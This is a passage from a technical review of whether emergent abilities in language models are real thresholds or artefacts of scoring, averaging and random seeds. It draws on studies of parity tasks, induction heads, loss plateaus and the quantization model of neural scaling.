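At 51% accuracy, ε is 0.01 and the loss is 0.6929, compared with 0.6931 for pure guessing. Accuracy is 2% of the way from guessing to perfection, but the loss is only 0.03% of the way. If the network instead gave correct answers with full confidence on 2% of the questions and even odds on the rest, its accuracy would again be 51%, but the loss would have fallen by 2%. The same gain in accuracy therefore lowers the loss much less when it comes from a slight edge on every question than when it comes from certain, correct answers to a few, and a partly learned parity provides little more than a slight edge.

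Sparse parity refutes the claim that every jump comes from the scoring rule, but not the narrower claim that many published jumps do. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs from GPT-3 and LaMDA, the curves became smoother. Parity is also an extreme case, because a nearly correct set of input bits predicts the answer no better than chance. Researchers would have to measure language models to find out whether they have plateaus of this kind.

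### Exam questions and a loss of 2.2

In the 2024 paper *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained more than 30 language models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted test scores against pre-training loss (the average loss on the training text) rather than model size. Their models are far weaker than current ones.

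The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team tested a saved copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models, with 0.3 to 6 billion parameters, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The 12 tests covered general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, exams, mathematics problems and working out what a pronoun refers to. There was one test of each kind in English and one in Chinese.

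Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning of training. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% on the correct token. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

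Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval in two continuous ways to check whether the scoring rule was responsible for the jump. The average probability of the right option stayed flat and then rose at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score also changed slope at that loss, but it had already been falling. They argue that this earlier fall wasn't progress. The next table shows why, using four invented models on four-option questions where each option is correct equally often.

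| What the model does | Accuracy | Average probability of the right option | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always puts 100% on option A | 25% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Always puts 25% on every option | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Knows 4% of the answers and puts 25% on every option otherwise | 28% | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Always puts 28% on the right option and 24% on each other one | 100% | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The first two models only guess, yet the second has half the Brier score of the first. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model does better than guessing, and the real models didn't score below 0.75 until their loss reached the threshold. The average probability given to the right option avoids this problem, since a model that guesses gets 0.25 however confident it is.

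Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had found smooth improvement using the Brier score. They suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of options, in which case guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on the task. If they are right, only the largest model beat guessing, and much of the smooth improvement would come from reduced overconfidence.

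### What the threshold does and doesn't establish

To do well on a multiple-choice exam, a model has to know the answer and connect it to the right letter. A model with only the first skill could behave like the second model in the table and appear not to know the answer under all three scores. Making the score continuous doesn't help, because all three are computed from the same four probabilities. Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the full text of each option would be a better check.

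Du and colleagues partly answer this with RACE, one of their reading tests. It uses a similar multiple-choice format, and scores on it improved from the start, so the format alone doesn't stop weak models from scoring above chance. But RACE supplies the information in a passage, and a model might learn to match answer letters to a passage before it can match them to facts it has to recall.

The evidence is weaker for the two mathematics tests, because their problems take several steps and the researchers scored the final answers by exact match without also scoring them continuously. Under Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, steady improvement at each step could produce those plateaus.

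Test size also limits how confidently we can call a plateau flat. MMLU has 14,042 questions, which gives a random error of about 0.4 percentage points near chance, so a gain of half a point could go unnoticed. C-Eval has only 1,346 questions, so its error is about 1.2 points.

All 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on the four tests, so the threshold was observed in only three training runs. Results from Meta's LLaMA models support the general link between loss and scores, but they cover other tests. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this study, because pre-training loss depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens.

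Even if the threshold is real, scores rise gradually, without a jump, as the loss falls below 2.2. Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, which doesn't require a sharp rise. Their results are good evidence that a plateau can remain under continuous scoring, at least on exam questions, but they aren't evidence of a sudden jump.

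### Sudden changes while a language model trains

Sharper changes appear within single training runs. The best-known example involves induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on the prediction. If "Kofi Mensah" appeared earlier in a text and "Kofi" has just appeared again, an induction head gives a large weight to the earlier "Mensah", which makes the model more likely to predict "Mensah" next.

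This takes two heads in different layers. The first gives each token a record of the token before it. The induction head, in a later layer, then searches those records for the current token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each model predicts tokens late in a text, where it has more context, than tokens near the beginning. This score is continuous because it is the difference between two losses. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025), it was below 0.15 at first and rose abruptly to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. At 0.4, the right token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability it would get near the start of the text.

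The change coincided with the formation of induction heads and happened in every model with more than one layer. It didn't happen in one-layer models, which fits the explanation because they can't combine two heads in sequence. This is strong evidence that a jump in a continuous score can come from a new mechanism inside a language model.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a similar case in masked language models such as BERT. Some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss dropped at the same time, and the models' grammatical ability improved soon afterwards. When the researchers suppressed these links during training, the models didn't develop the same ability, so the links helped cause the improvement.

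### Progress inside the network before the drop

These studies explain what changed at the jump. To test whether a plateau hides gradual progress, researchers need to measure something inside the network before the jump. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their small transformer showed grokking as it learned modular addition, in which it had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113.

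By examining the finished network, they found that it treated each number as an angle, so that adding numbers became adding angles. It relied on the school identity

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

for a few particular frequencies. They then went back to earlier copies and measured the loss with only those frequencies kept, and again with only those frequencies removed. Both measures showed that the network was building its method gradually before its accuracy on new examples jumped. The jump came later, as training removed the memorised answers. As with the Fourier gap in parities, the researchers had to know the solution before they could measure progress towards it.

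In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied networks that receive fresh examples at every step and therefore have nothing to memorise. In their main task, a transformer with one layer and one attention head reads 16 numbers. It writes out the first number and then, for each neighbouring pair, the remainder when the pair's sum is divided by 17. If the input begins 5, 9, 14, the output begins 5, 14, 6.

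It learned to copy the first number quickly, but its loss then stayed high for about 100 steps before dropping. For every output, the researchers knew which inputs the network needed, so they could calculate how much of its attention was in the right place:

attention progress = attention on the needed inputs / total attention

This share rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over the run, more gradually than accuracy, and was already well above zero during the plateau. Meanwhile, the network repeatedly output the same number. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were identical to the next one, and this repetition faded as its attention improved.

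They also changed the attention directly. Multiplying the weights on the needed inputs by 10 from the start made the network learn sooner, while multiplying them by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau last much longer. When they fixed the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) and the weights that determine attention at their final values and retrained everything else, the plateau disappeared. Starting with the final version of the layers after attention didn't remove it.

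This is better evidence than a measure that merely rises before the drop, because it shows that slow learning of the attention pattern causes most of the plateau. Gopalani and Hu say that why the pattern is slow to learn is still an open question. They also found plateaus in other small tasks, such as adding numbers of up to four digits.

Their tests on real language models were more limited, and they didn't check whether attention was gradually improving in these models before a particular ability appeared. Four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, went through an early stage in which their internal representations of different tokens were nearly identical and many of their outputs repeated one token. OLMo-2, which has 7 billion parameters, had similarly collapsed representations in the earliest saved copy and had mostly recovered by the next.

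### Why attention is slow to find the right token

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) explain one such plateau mathematically in *The emergence of sparse attention*. Their network receives T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and must learn both to attend to the last token and to apply a fixed rule to it. Let w be the amount of the rule it has learned, which has to reach √d, and let a be the extra attention score of the last token. Both start at zero.

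At first, the right token gets only 1/T of the attention, so the rule is slow to learn. The network also has no reason to prefer the right token until it knows some of the rule. While attention on the right token is still small, the equations of Zucchet and colleagues simplify to

dw/dt = eᵃ / (T√d)

da/dt = w eᵃ / (T√d)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives da/dw = w, so a = w²/2. Putting this back into the first equation shows that w would become infinite at about

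t = 1.25 × T√d

Growth actually slows once the token has most of the attention. The table applies this to 512 tokens of 64 numbers each, for which w has to reach 8.

| Amount of the rule learned (w) | Share of the time to divergence | Attention on the right token | Loss compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 68% | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 95% | 1.4% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 15% | 89% |

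After two thirds of the time, the network has learned an eighth of the rule, but the loss has fallen by less than a thousandth. The loss is an ordinary squared error, so this isn't caused by a threshold in the scoring. Each of the two parts of the solution slows the learning of the other at first, then speeds it up. In simulations of the simplified network, the length of the plateau was close to 1.5 × T^0.99 × d^0.49, which matches the predicted dependence on T and d.

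If the relevant token appears B times in the input, it receives B times as much attention at the start of training, and the plateau is about B times shorter. Showing one particular token more often across the training examples also shortens the plateau, because the network learns the rule for that token first and then uses that rule to find the right position.

Standard two-layer transformers showed the same general behaviour, but with different exponents. Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers on a task that requires induction heads, in which the network reads a list of token pairs and must then give the partner of one token. Doubling the number of pairs multiplied the learning time by almost five. Repetition within the input made the ability appear up to four times sooner, but too much repetition led the network to learn shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent partner.

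Researchers had also blamed long plateaus on softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1, because it can make gradients very small. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) argues that this might explain a plateau's length but not the sudden drop at its end. In their main experiments, Gopalani and Hu used linear attention, which has no softmax, and still saw an abrupt drop. So softmax isn't necessary for sudden learning over training time.

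### A smooth loss with a jump in the words

Hong and Hong studied a small Shakespeare model whose loss changed smoothly while its words changed abruptly, the opposite of a parity network. They trained it five times for 600 epochs and regularly sampled 30,000 characters. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of its correct words began to rise from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and the number of different misspelt words peaked.

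They argue that the scoring rule can't explain this, because they used continuous statistics, such as how evenly correct words were spread through the text. But all of those statistics start from an all-or-nothing decision, because a string of letters counts as correct only if the whole string is a word in the training text. If the chance of getting each character right rises from 60% to 80%, the chance of completing a three-letter word and the space after it rises from 13% to 41%. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore predicts a steep rise in correct words alongside a smooth loss.

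Hong and Hong also treat the agreement between their statistics as independent confirmation, but they calculated most of these statistics from the same counts of correct and incorrect words. How sudden the change looks depends on the statistic. Some peak within about 20 epochs, whereas correct vocabulary grows fastest over about 150 epochs. The study gives little reason to think that a jump remains when the scoring is continuous.

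### Copy heads and two kinds of transition

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (June 2026) gives a theory of how the amount of training data affects the finished network. It analyses a copy head, the first of the two heads needed for an induction head, in a one-layer network whose task is to output the previous token at each position.

The theory describes attention as a mixture of two patterns. One spreads attention equally over the whole text, and the other puts it all on the previous token. Training balances how well the mixture fits the examples against a penalty for large weights, and the fit matters more as the number of examples grows. The theory gives the mixture that best balances the two for each amount of data.

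With softmax, equal attention incurs no penalty, because equal scores produce it. Attending more to the previous token requires giving it a higher score, and the penalty grows with the square of the difference in scores. In a text of 25 tokens, raising that token's share from 4% to 10% requires a score difference of about 1, and raising it to 90% requires about 5.4. The benefit also grows faster than the share while the share is small. As a result, the network can have two good solutions, nearly equal attention and strong copying, with worse ones between them.

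With little data, nearly equal attention works better than copying. Copying improves as the number of examples increases. At about 300 examples it becomes the best solution, and the loss drops in a first-order transition.

Linear attention has no such default, because its weights don't have to add up to 1. With very little data, the network ignores the text altogether. As the data increases, equal attention grows continuously from zero, which is a second-order transition. The formula predicts that this begins at about 23 examples, and in the trained networks it was clearly visible by 100. Attention then moves gradually towards the previous token, without a phase transition, and the copying pattern begins to show at around 300 examples. Networks trained in the usual way followed both sets of predictions closely, although for linear attention the researchers reported only the runs that reached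 the best solution.

The softmax result supports the view that some sudden gains are real thresholds. The attention pattern jumps along with the loss, so inspecting finished networks trained on fewer than 300 examples wouldn't reveal gradual progress. The researchers' conclusion that nobody could foresee such a jump by observing the network is too strong as a general claim, because their own formula predicts where the jump occurs. But the result does mean that a series of networks trained on less data might give no warning.

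This doesn't contradict the abrupt learning that Gopalani and Hu found with linear attention. They followed one network over training time, while the copy-head theory describes how finished networks differ when trained on different amounts of data. A change can be sudden over training time but gradual as the amount of data grows. The theory also covers only one layer and one head, with random tokens and the correct copy supplied as the label. Nobody has yet extended its detailed predictions to a complete induction head or to ordinary text.

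### From training time to scale

Most of this evidence is about changes during training, but the original claim about emergent abilities was about scale. A plateau during training produces a jump between model sizes only if developers stop training after the large models have left the plateau but before the small ones have.

Induction heads don't meet this condition in most published comparisons. Models of different sizes all formed them after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. GPT-3's eight sizes were all trained on 300 billion tokens, at least 60 times as many, so the formation of induction heads can't explain why only the large ones could add. However, a one-layer model never forms them, no matter how long it trains, so there is a real threshold in size between one layer and two.

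Du and colleagues link the two axes most clearly. Scores in their study depended on loss and hardly on model size, so a model should start to beat chance when its loss reaches 2.2, whatever its combination of size and data. For a fixed amount of data, they combine this threshold with the usual scaling law, using the number of parameters in place of computation.

Suppose the floor L∞ is 1.7, the exponent α is 0.3 and a model with 1 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.5. Reaching 2.2 with the same data would take 4.8 billion parameters. Every smaller model trained on that data would score at chance, so there would appear to be a threshold in model size. But a smaller model could also reach 2.2 by training on more data, as their 1.5-billion-parameter model did.

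The other studies don't settle whether size matters in this way. The equations for sparse attention predict how input length and rule complexity affect the plateau, but they have no separate term for network size. Zucchet and colleagues note that graphs of emergent abilities often use total computation, which is roughly size multiplied by training steps. Such graphs can't show whether the large models succeeded because they trained for longer, had more capacity, or both.

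One way to test this would be to keep training the small models well past the point where the large ones succeed. If the small models then gained the ability too, the jump between sizes would have come from stopping their training early. If they stayed on the plateau while their average loss kept falling, as one-layer models do with induction heads, that would be much better evidence for a threshold in size.

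## How averages over skills and runs hide or create jumps

As Ganguli and colleagues argued, performance on single tasks can jump while the average loss falls smoothly. That doesn't explain why the average follows a power law instead of some other smooth curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that the power law is the sum of a very large number of small jumps. Averages over training runs can hide jumps too. But most published graphs show just one run per model size, which can create a jump that the average run doesn't have.

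### A smooth curve made of steps

Michaud and colleagues assume that networks learn in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A piece might be a fact or a simple procedure, such as continuing a numbered list, and a network either has it or doesn't. The network learns these skills in order of how often they help, and the frequencies follow a power law. If each example depends on exactly one skill, the share of examples that need skill k is

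pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / Z

where Z makes the shares add up to 1. Let the loss on an example be b before the network has learned the relevant skill and a afterwards. Once the network has the first n skills, only examples that need a later skill still cost b, so the average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

For large n, the sum is close to the area under the frequency curve beyond n, which gives

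L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α) / (αZ)

This is a power law with a floor, like the scaling laws for real models. Three further assumptions connect n to size, data and training time:

- If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α).
- If the network needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) for a dataset of size D, and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).
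- If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, training steps have the same exponent as data.

The table shows the case α = 1, with a = 0, b = 1 and an assumed 1,000 steps to learn the first skill.

| Skills learned (n) | Share of examples that need skill n | Steps to learn it | Average loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1,000 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 15% | 4,000 | 0.24 |
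| 4 | 3.8% | 16,000 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.95% | 64,000 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.24% | 256,000 | 0.037 |
| 32 | 0.06% | 1,024,000 | 0.019 |

Further down the table, each fourfold increase in steps comes closer to halving the loss, as the exponent of ½ predicts. On a test of skill 32 alone, the network would fail completely for a million steps and then succeed completely. The average loss falls by only 0.0006 at that point, too little to notice on a graph.

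In language models α is much smaller. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 for the Pythia models, and at that value halving the loss takes about 4,000 times as many skills.

### Five hundred parities at once

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset with known skills, which they made by combining 500 sparse parity tasks. Each example has 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is on, and it indicates the example's task. The other 100 are random, and the label is the parity of three of them, with a different three chosen at random for each task. The task frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4, so about a third of the examples come from the most common task and one in 17,000 from the rarest. With batches of 20,000, the rarest task appears about once per step.

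The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 ReLU neurons. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped. These drops came at different times, roughly from the most frequent task to the least, and the average loss fell smoothly as an approximate power law. The same pattern appeared across different network sizes and amounts of data, though the results were noisier for size, possibly because the starting weights influence which tasks a small network learns.

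The exponents agreed less well with the theory. With α = 0.4, the loss should fall as a power law in training steps with an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. Rare tasks took less time to learn than expected, because learning time scaled as task frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. This alone would raise the exponent to only about 0.35. The limited number of tasks probably raises it further, since the loss has to approach zero once the network has learned all 500.

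A smooth overall loss also requires many skills, learned at widely spread times. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a one-layer transformer learned 16 equally common parities of three bits each. The overall loss had visible plateaus and jumps. The researchers examined one jump and found that it matched the learning of a single parity. The order in which the model learned the parities varied with the random seed.

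### Versions that can be solved exactly

The quantization model assumes that each skill arrives abruptly but doesn't derive the jump from training. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derive it in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, using a simplified model of the same parity problem. Their model starts with a ready-made function for each skill, which outputs the right parity on that skill's examples and zero on all others. It only has to learn how strongly to use each function, and this strength R is the product of two parameters.

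Because the two parameters multiply, an increase in one speeds up the growth of the other. If full strength is 1, η is the step size and T is training time, then

Rₖ(T) = 1 / [1 + (1/Rₖ(0) − 1) e^(−2ηpₖT)]

This is an S-shaped curve. A skill that starts at a strength of 0.001 takes about two and a half times as long to reach 95% as it does to reach 5%, so each rise is fairly quick but far from vertical. Frequency only multiplies time in the formula, so all skills follow the same curve at different speeds.

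A real network doesn't start with these functions and must learn them. Nam and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary network on one parity and fitted a single correction for each resource. The network learned 22 times more slowly than the formula predicted, and it needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons. Nam and colleagues then predicted the results for five parities of different frequencies. The next table follows from their formulas with α = 0.6.

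| Skill | Share of examples | Time to learn, relative to the first | Size of dataset needed | Hidden neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1,300 | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4,100 | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 7,800 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 9.2 | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 13 | 17,700 | 20 |

The predictions were close to the measured curves for all three resources, even though they relied only on corrections from one skill and on how often each skill occurred. In a transformer, the time at which a skill appeared also grew with its rank, as predicted. It helped that all five skills were equally hard, whereas real skills would differ in difficulty.

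The network took longer to perfect a skill than the formula predicted, because several neurons contributed to it at different speeds. It also improved more abruptly with data than predicted, perhaps because it treated a handful of examples of a rare skill as noise. Results for narrow networks varied a lot between runs, because some networks used their few neurons for a rarer skill before a more common one.

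Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, removed the ready-made functions. Their target is a sum of many functions, each of which depends on the input along a single direction, and the network has to find all the directions. The strength of the p-th function is proportional to p^(−β). Let u be the square of the cosine between a neuron's weights and a direction of strength a. For one simple choice of function, u at first grows as

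du/dt = 8au², so u(t) = 1 / (1/u₀ − 8at)

This is the kind of runaway growth that produced the plateau in the disjoint-PolyNet. With 1,000 inputs, u typically starts at about 0.001. It reaches only 0.002 halfway to the time when the formula diverges, and 0.1 after 99% of that time.

The time to learn a direction is inversely proportional to a × u₀, where a is the strength of the signal and u₀ is how closely some neuron happens to point in that direction at the start. This kind of luck also mattered for single parities. The hard part of the proof is showing that the neurons don't interfere with each other. Once a neuron has found a direction, the corresponding function no longer contributes to the error, and the other neurons find different directions. The result assumes Gaussian inputs, perpendicular directions, tiny starting weights and far more inputs than functions.

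Each function contributes p^(−2β) to the squared error, so 2β corresponds to α + 1 in the other two models. The table below makes that substitution.

| Theory | Order of learning | Exponent for training time | Exponent for data | Exponent for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Frequency | α/(α+1) | α/(α+1) | α |
| Nam and colleagues | Frequency | α/(α+1) | α/(α+1) | α |
| Ren and colleagues | Strength and initial luck | 2α/(α+1), fixed step size | α/(α+1), step size suited to the amount of data | α |

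The three theories agree on data and size but not on time, and the quantization model's predictions for the 500 parities were also worst for time. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the exponent for size well but usually underestimates the one for steps. The paper proposes the Domino model as an alternative. In that model, the time to reach the n-th skill can be proportional to n when training uses an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. The exponents for steps and size are then equal.

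### Whether language models learn in discrete pieces

Michaud and colleagues looked for the same structure in Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. They recorded the loss on about 10 million individual tokens. If each token depended on one skill, as each example does in the parity dataset, the losses should fall into two groups, for skills learned and not learned, but they did not. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several.

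Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a token "monogenic" if it depends on one skill and "polygenic" if it depends on many. The loss on a polygenic token falls a little as the model gains each skill. This could also explain why some BIG-Bench tasks improve steadily, if the skills they need are spread out in the learning order, while others jump, if those skills are close together. However, almost any smooth curve can be described as the sum of enough small steps. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it might be simpler to assume a smooth process and that, with only one run per size, the sharp drops might be noise.

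They also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and computed the gradient of the loss for each. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, because such tokens probably rely on the same parts of the network. Many groups had a recognizable task in common. In one, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers, although the tokens themselves were different.

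The theory predicts that group sizes fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08, and the measured exponent was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues count this as rough agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But that uncertainty is more than twice the exponent of 0.083 that the theory is meant to explain. On the parity dataset, where the correct value was −1.4, their method gave about −1.1. The groups suggest that language models have some reusable skills, but they hardly support the power law.

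Two simplifications also look doubtful for language. The model treats skills as independent, although some surely require others. It also lets parameters and data limit learning separately, whereas a larger language model can often make up for having less data. The parity experiments show that abrupt gains on individual skills can add up to a smooth scaling law, but for language models this remains a plausible hypothesis.

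### The same network trained 200 times

All the theories so far describe a typical run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues studied how much runs differ. They trained small transformers to count and to add, using 250 seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. For counting, the network received two numbers and wrote out every number from the first to the second. For addition, it received hints that marked the position of each digit and wrote the answer backwards.

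The researchers trained the networks on counting sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. For addition, they trained on up to 35 digits and tested on 40. They varied the number of layers and the width separately, using one to eight layers for counting and one to twelve for addition.

At many sizes, the scores fell into a high cluster and a low one, with few networks in between. At larger sizes, more of the runs landed in the high cluster, so the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size. The average score, the share of runs that scored above 20% on addition, and the average score of those runs all rose more gradually.

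There was also a real threshold, at a smaller size than the jump. In the addition task, the high cluster appeared abruptly at three layers, or at a width of two attention heads per layer, and every run below that size failed. In the counting task, one-layer networks of any width were nearly perfect at the training lengths but never handled longer sequences. The researchers regard the threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at that size still failed, so someone who trained a single network would probably overestimate it.

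On the counting task, the average score fell and then rose again as the researchers made the networks wider. The average among successful runs improved throughout, so the overall average fell only because fewer runs succeeded. A temporary fall in the chance of success might also explain why scores fall before they rise on the tasks Wei mentioned.

### How one run per size can mislead

To see how such results would look on a normal scaling graph, suppose failed runs always score 5%, while successful runs become more common and score higher as the model grows.

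| Model size | Chance of success | Score if successful | Average over runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 35% | 60% | 24% | 5% |
| 3 | 65% | 70% | 47% | 70% |
| 4 | 90% | 80% | 73% | 80% |

With one run at each size, the graph has a 71% chance of showing a single leap from 5% to at least 60%. The leap comes at size 3 in 34% of all cases, and at sizes 2 and 4 in 18% each. In another 25%, the score drops back at some point. In 2%, all four runs succeed and the graph climbs smoothly from 50% to 80%. Researchers could honestly report any of these curves, though nothing in the example changes suddenly with size.

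Rosie Zhao and colleagues found such curves among their counting results. They used BIG-Bench's measures of linearity and breakthroughness to pick out the smoothest and most abrupt curves. One seed gave a nearly steady rise, while another gave a sharp jump. But networks of different sizes have different numbers of weights, so the same seed produces unrelated starting points at each size, and each curve is in effect a series of independent draws.

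The average over runs can mislead in a different way. At size 3 in the example, the average is 47%, but a developer who trains one model will get either 5% or 70%.

### Is the split itself a product of the scoring?

Exact match could create two clusters out of small differences between runs, for the same reason that it can turn a smooth rise into a jump. The researchers therefore rescored the addition runs with a continuous measure. For each problem they took the highest loss on any token of the answer, then averaged over problems. The runs still formed two clusters at the sizes where accuracy had split most evenly.

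This answers part of the objection. The highest loss has no cut-off, but it is still a strict measure because one bad token counts as much as a completely wrong answer. The team chose it because errors were so rare that an average over all tokens would have hidden them. Their tests on a language model are more convincing on this point, since two clusters also appeared in its ordinary loss.

### Evidence beyond small synthetic tasks

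Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers started from two trained models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU. In the main comparison, they repeated this with 80 random seeds.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't give a valid answer. With 10% MMLU questions, the runs split into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above. With more than 20%, every run scored around or above 25%. The larger model's runs already did so with 10%. The smaller model's loss on MMLU showed a statistically significant split, but its loss on ordinary training text formed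 a single smooth peak. An experimenter who looked only at the training loss would therefore have had no reason to suspect that the runs differed.

These results mostly concern the answer format, since many runs in the upper cluster had learned little more than how to pick a letter. The smaller model trained for two passes over the data and the larger for five, so size may not explain the whole difference between them. Runs that share nearly all their starting weights may also vary less than runs trained from scratch, or vary differently.

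For a third task, the researchers trained transformers from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting, to turn statements into questions. "The dog that can swim will sleep" should become "Will the dog that can swim sleep?", but a network that always moves the first auxiliary verb would start with "Can". The training questions fitted both this rule and the correct one. On a test that separated the two rules, networks with three layers scored around 70%. Networks with six layers were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

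In this task, even the average over seeds jumped from near zero to 80% when the share of sentences that favoured the correct rule reached 10%. So the chance of success can change abruptly, and a jump can remain after averaging over many runs.

The best evidence from ordinary language models comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, which uses Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten fully trained models at each size, each from a different seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

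In the runs plotted in detail, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive saved copies of the model, usually 1,000 training steps apart. Giving the earlier copy the later copy's attention patterns in up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain. The jump therefore appears in a continuous score and has an identifiable cause inside the network. All the tasks were elementary, the main results rely on one prompt per task, and every model had fewer than a billion parameters.

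For other abilities, training settings can matter more than the random seed. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) repeated six combinations of batch size and context length with three seeds. A power law in those two quantities fitted the number of updates before induction heads formed, with an R² of 0.97. Doubling the context length cut the number of updates by about a third. The timing of an ability that every sufficiently deep transformer acquires can therefore be fairly regular.

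Random seeds seem to matter most for small models and rare words. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the predictions of models trained with different seeds disagree. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was also less reliable on infrequent words, which fits the idea that rare skills depend more on the seed.

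Training runs can also split into successes and failures in practical work. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger one, using about 700 examples from health care, insurance and fitness. Training succeeded with some random seeds and collapsed with others. The study used only three to six seeds per method, too few to show how often collapse happens.

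### Three averages to keep apart

A smooth or abrupt curve has a different meaning depending on what the experimenter has averaged.

| Quantity | Question it answers | What it can hide or create |
|---|---|---|
| Average over skills, one run | How good is this model overall? | Hides jumps in single skills |
| Average over seeds, one skill | How does the expected score change with scale? | Hides a split between success and failure |
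| One run per size, one skill | What did these particular models do? | Can turn a gradual change in the chance of success into a jump |

Researchers who claim a threshold should report the share of runs that succeed separately from the score of those runs. If the share goes from 0% to 100% between neighbouring model sizes, the threshold is real and sharp. If it climbs slowly, the jump in any one series of models was partly luck.

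A handful of seeds is rarely enough to show how often runs fail. If a quarter of runs fail, three seeds will all succeed 42% of the time, and it takes 11 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from ten seeds has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for 200 seeds.

The curves for GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM are based on one training run per model size, so a jump could mean either that an ability became possible at that size or that it became more likely to appear. Luck is an unlikely cause of the jump in arithmetic, but it could easily have shifted the size at which each model family improved. Repeating the largest runs is still too expensive, but training several seeds at the smaller sizes is affordable and would at least show whether an ability that seems absent there occasionally appears.

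## Whether gains can be forecast, and what safety testing assumes

A steep gain can be easy to forecast. Suppose that the success rate Q on a task depends on training computation C like this:

−log Q = A / C^α

This is the exact-match formula with computation in place of the number of parameters. If α is 0.5, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will succeed 3% of the time with four times the computation, 18% with 16 times and 42% with 64 times. The graph would seem to show a jump, but two precise measurements at low success rates would be enough to calculate A and α and predict the rest of the curve.

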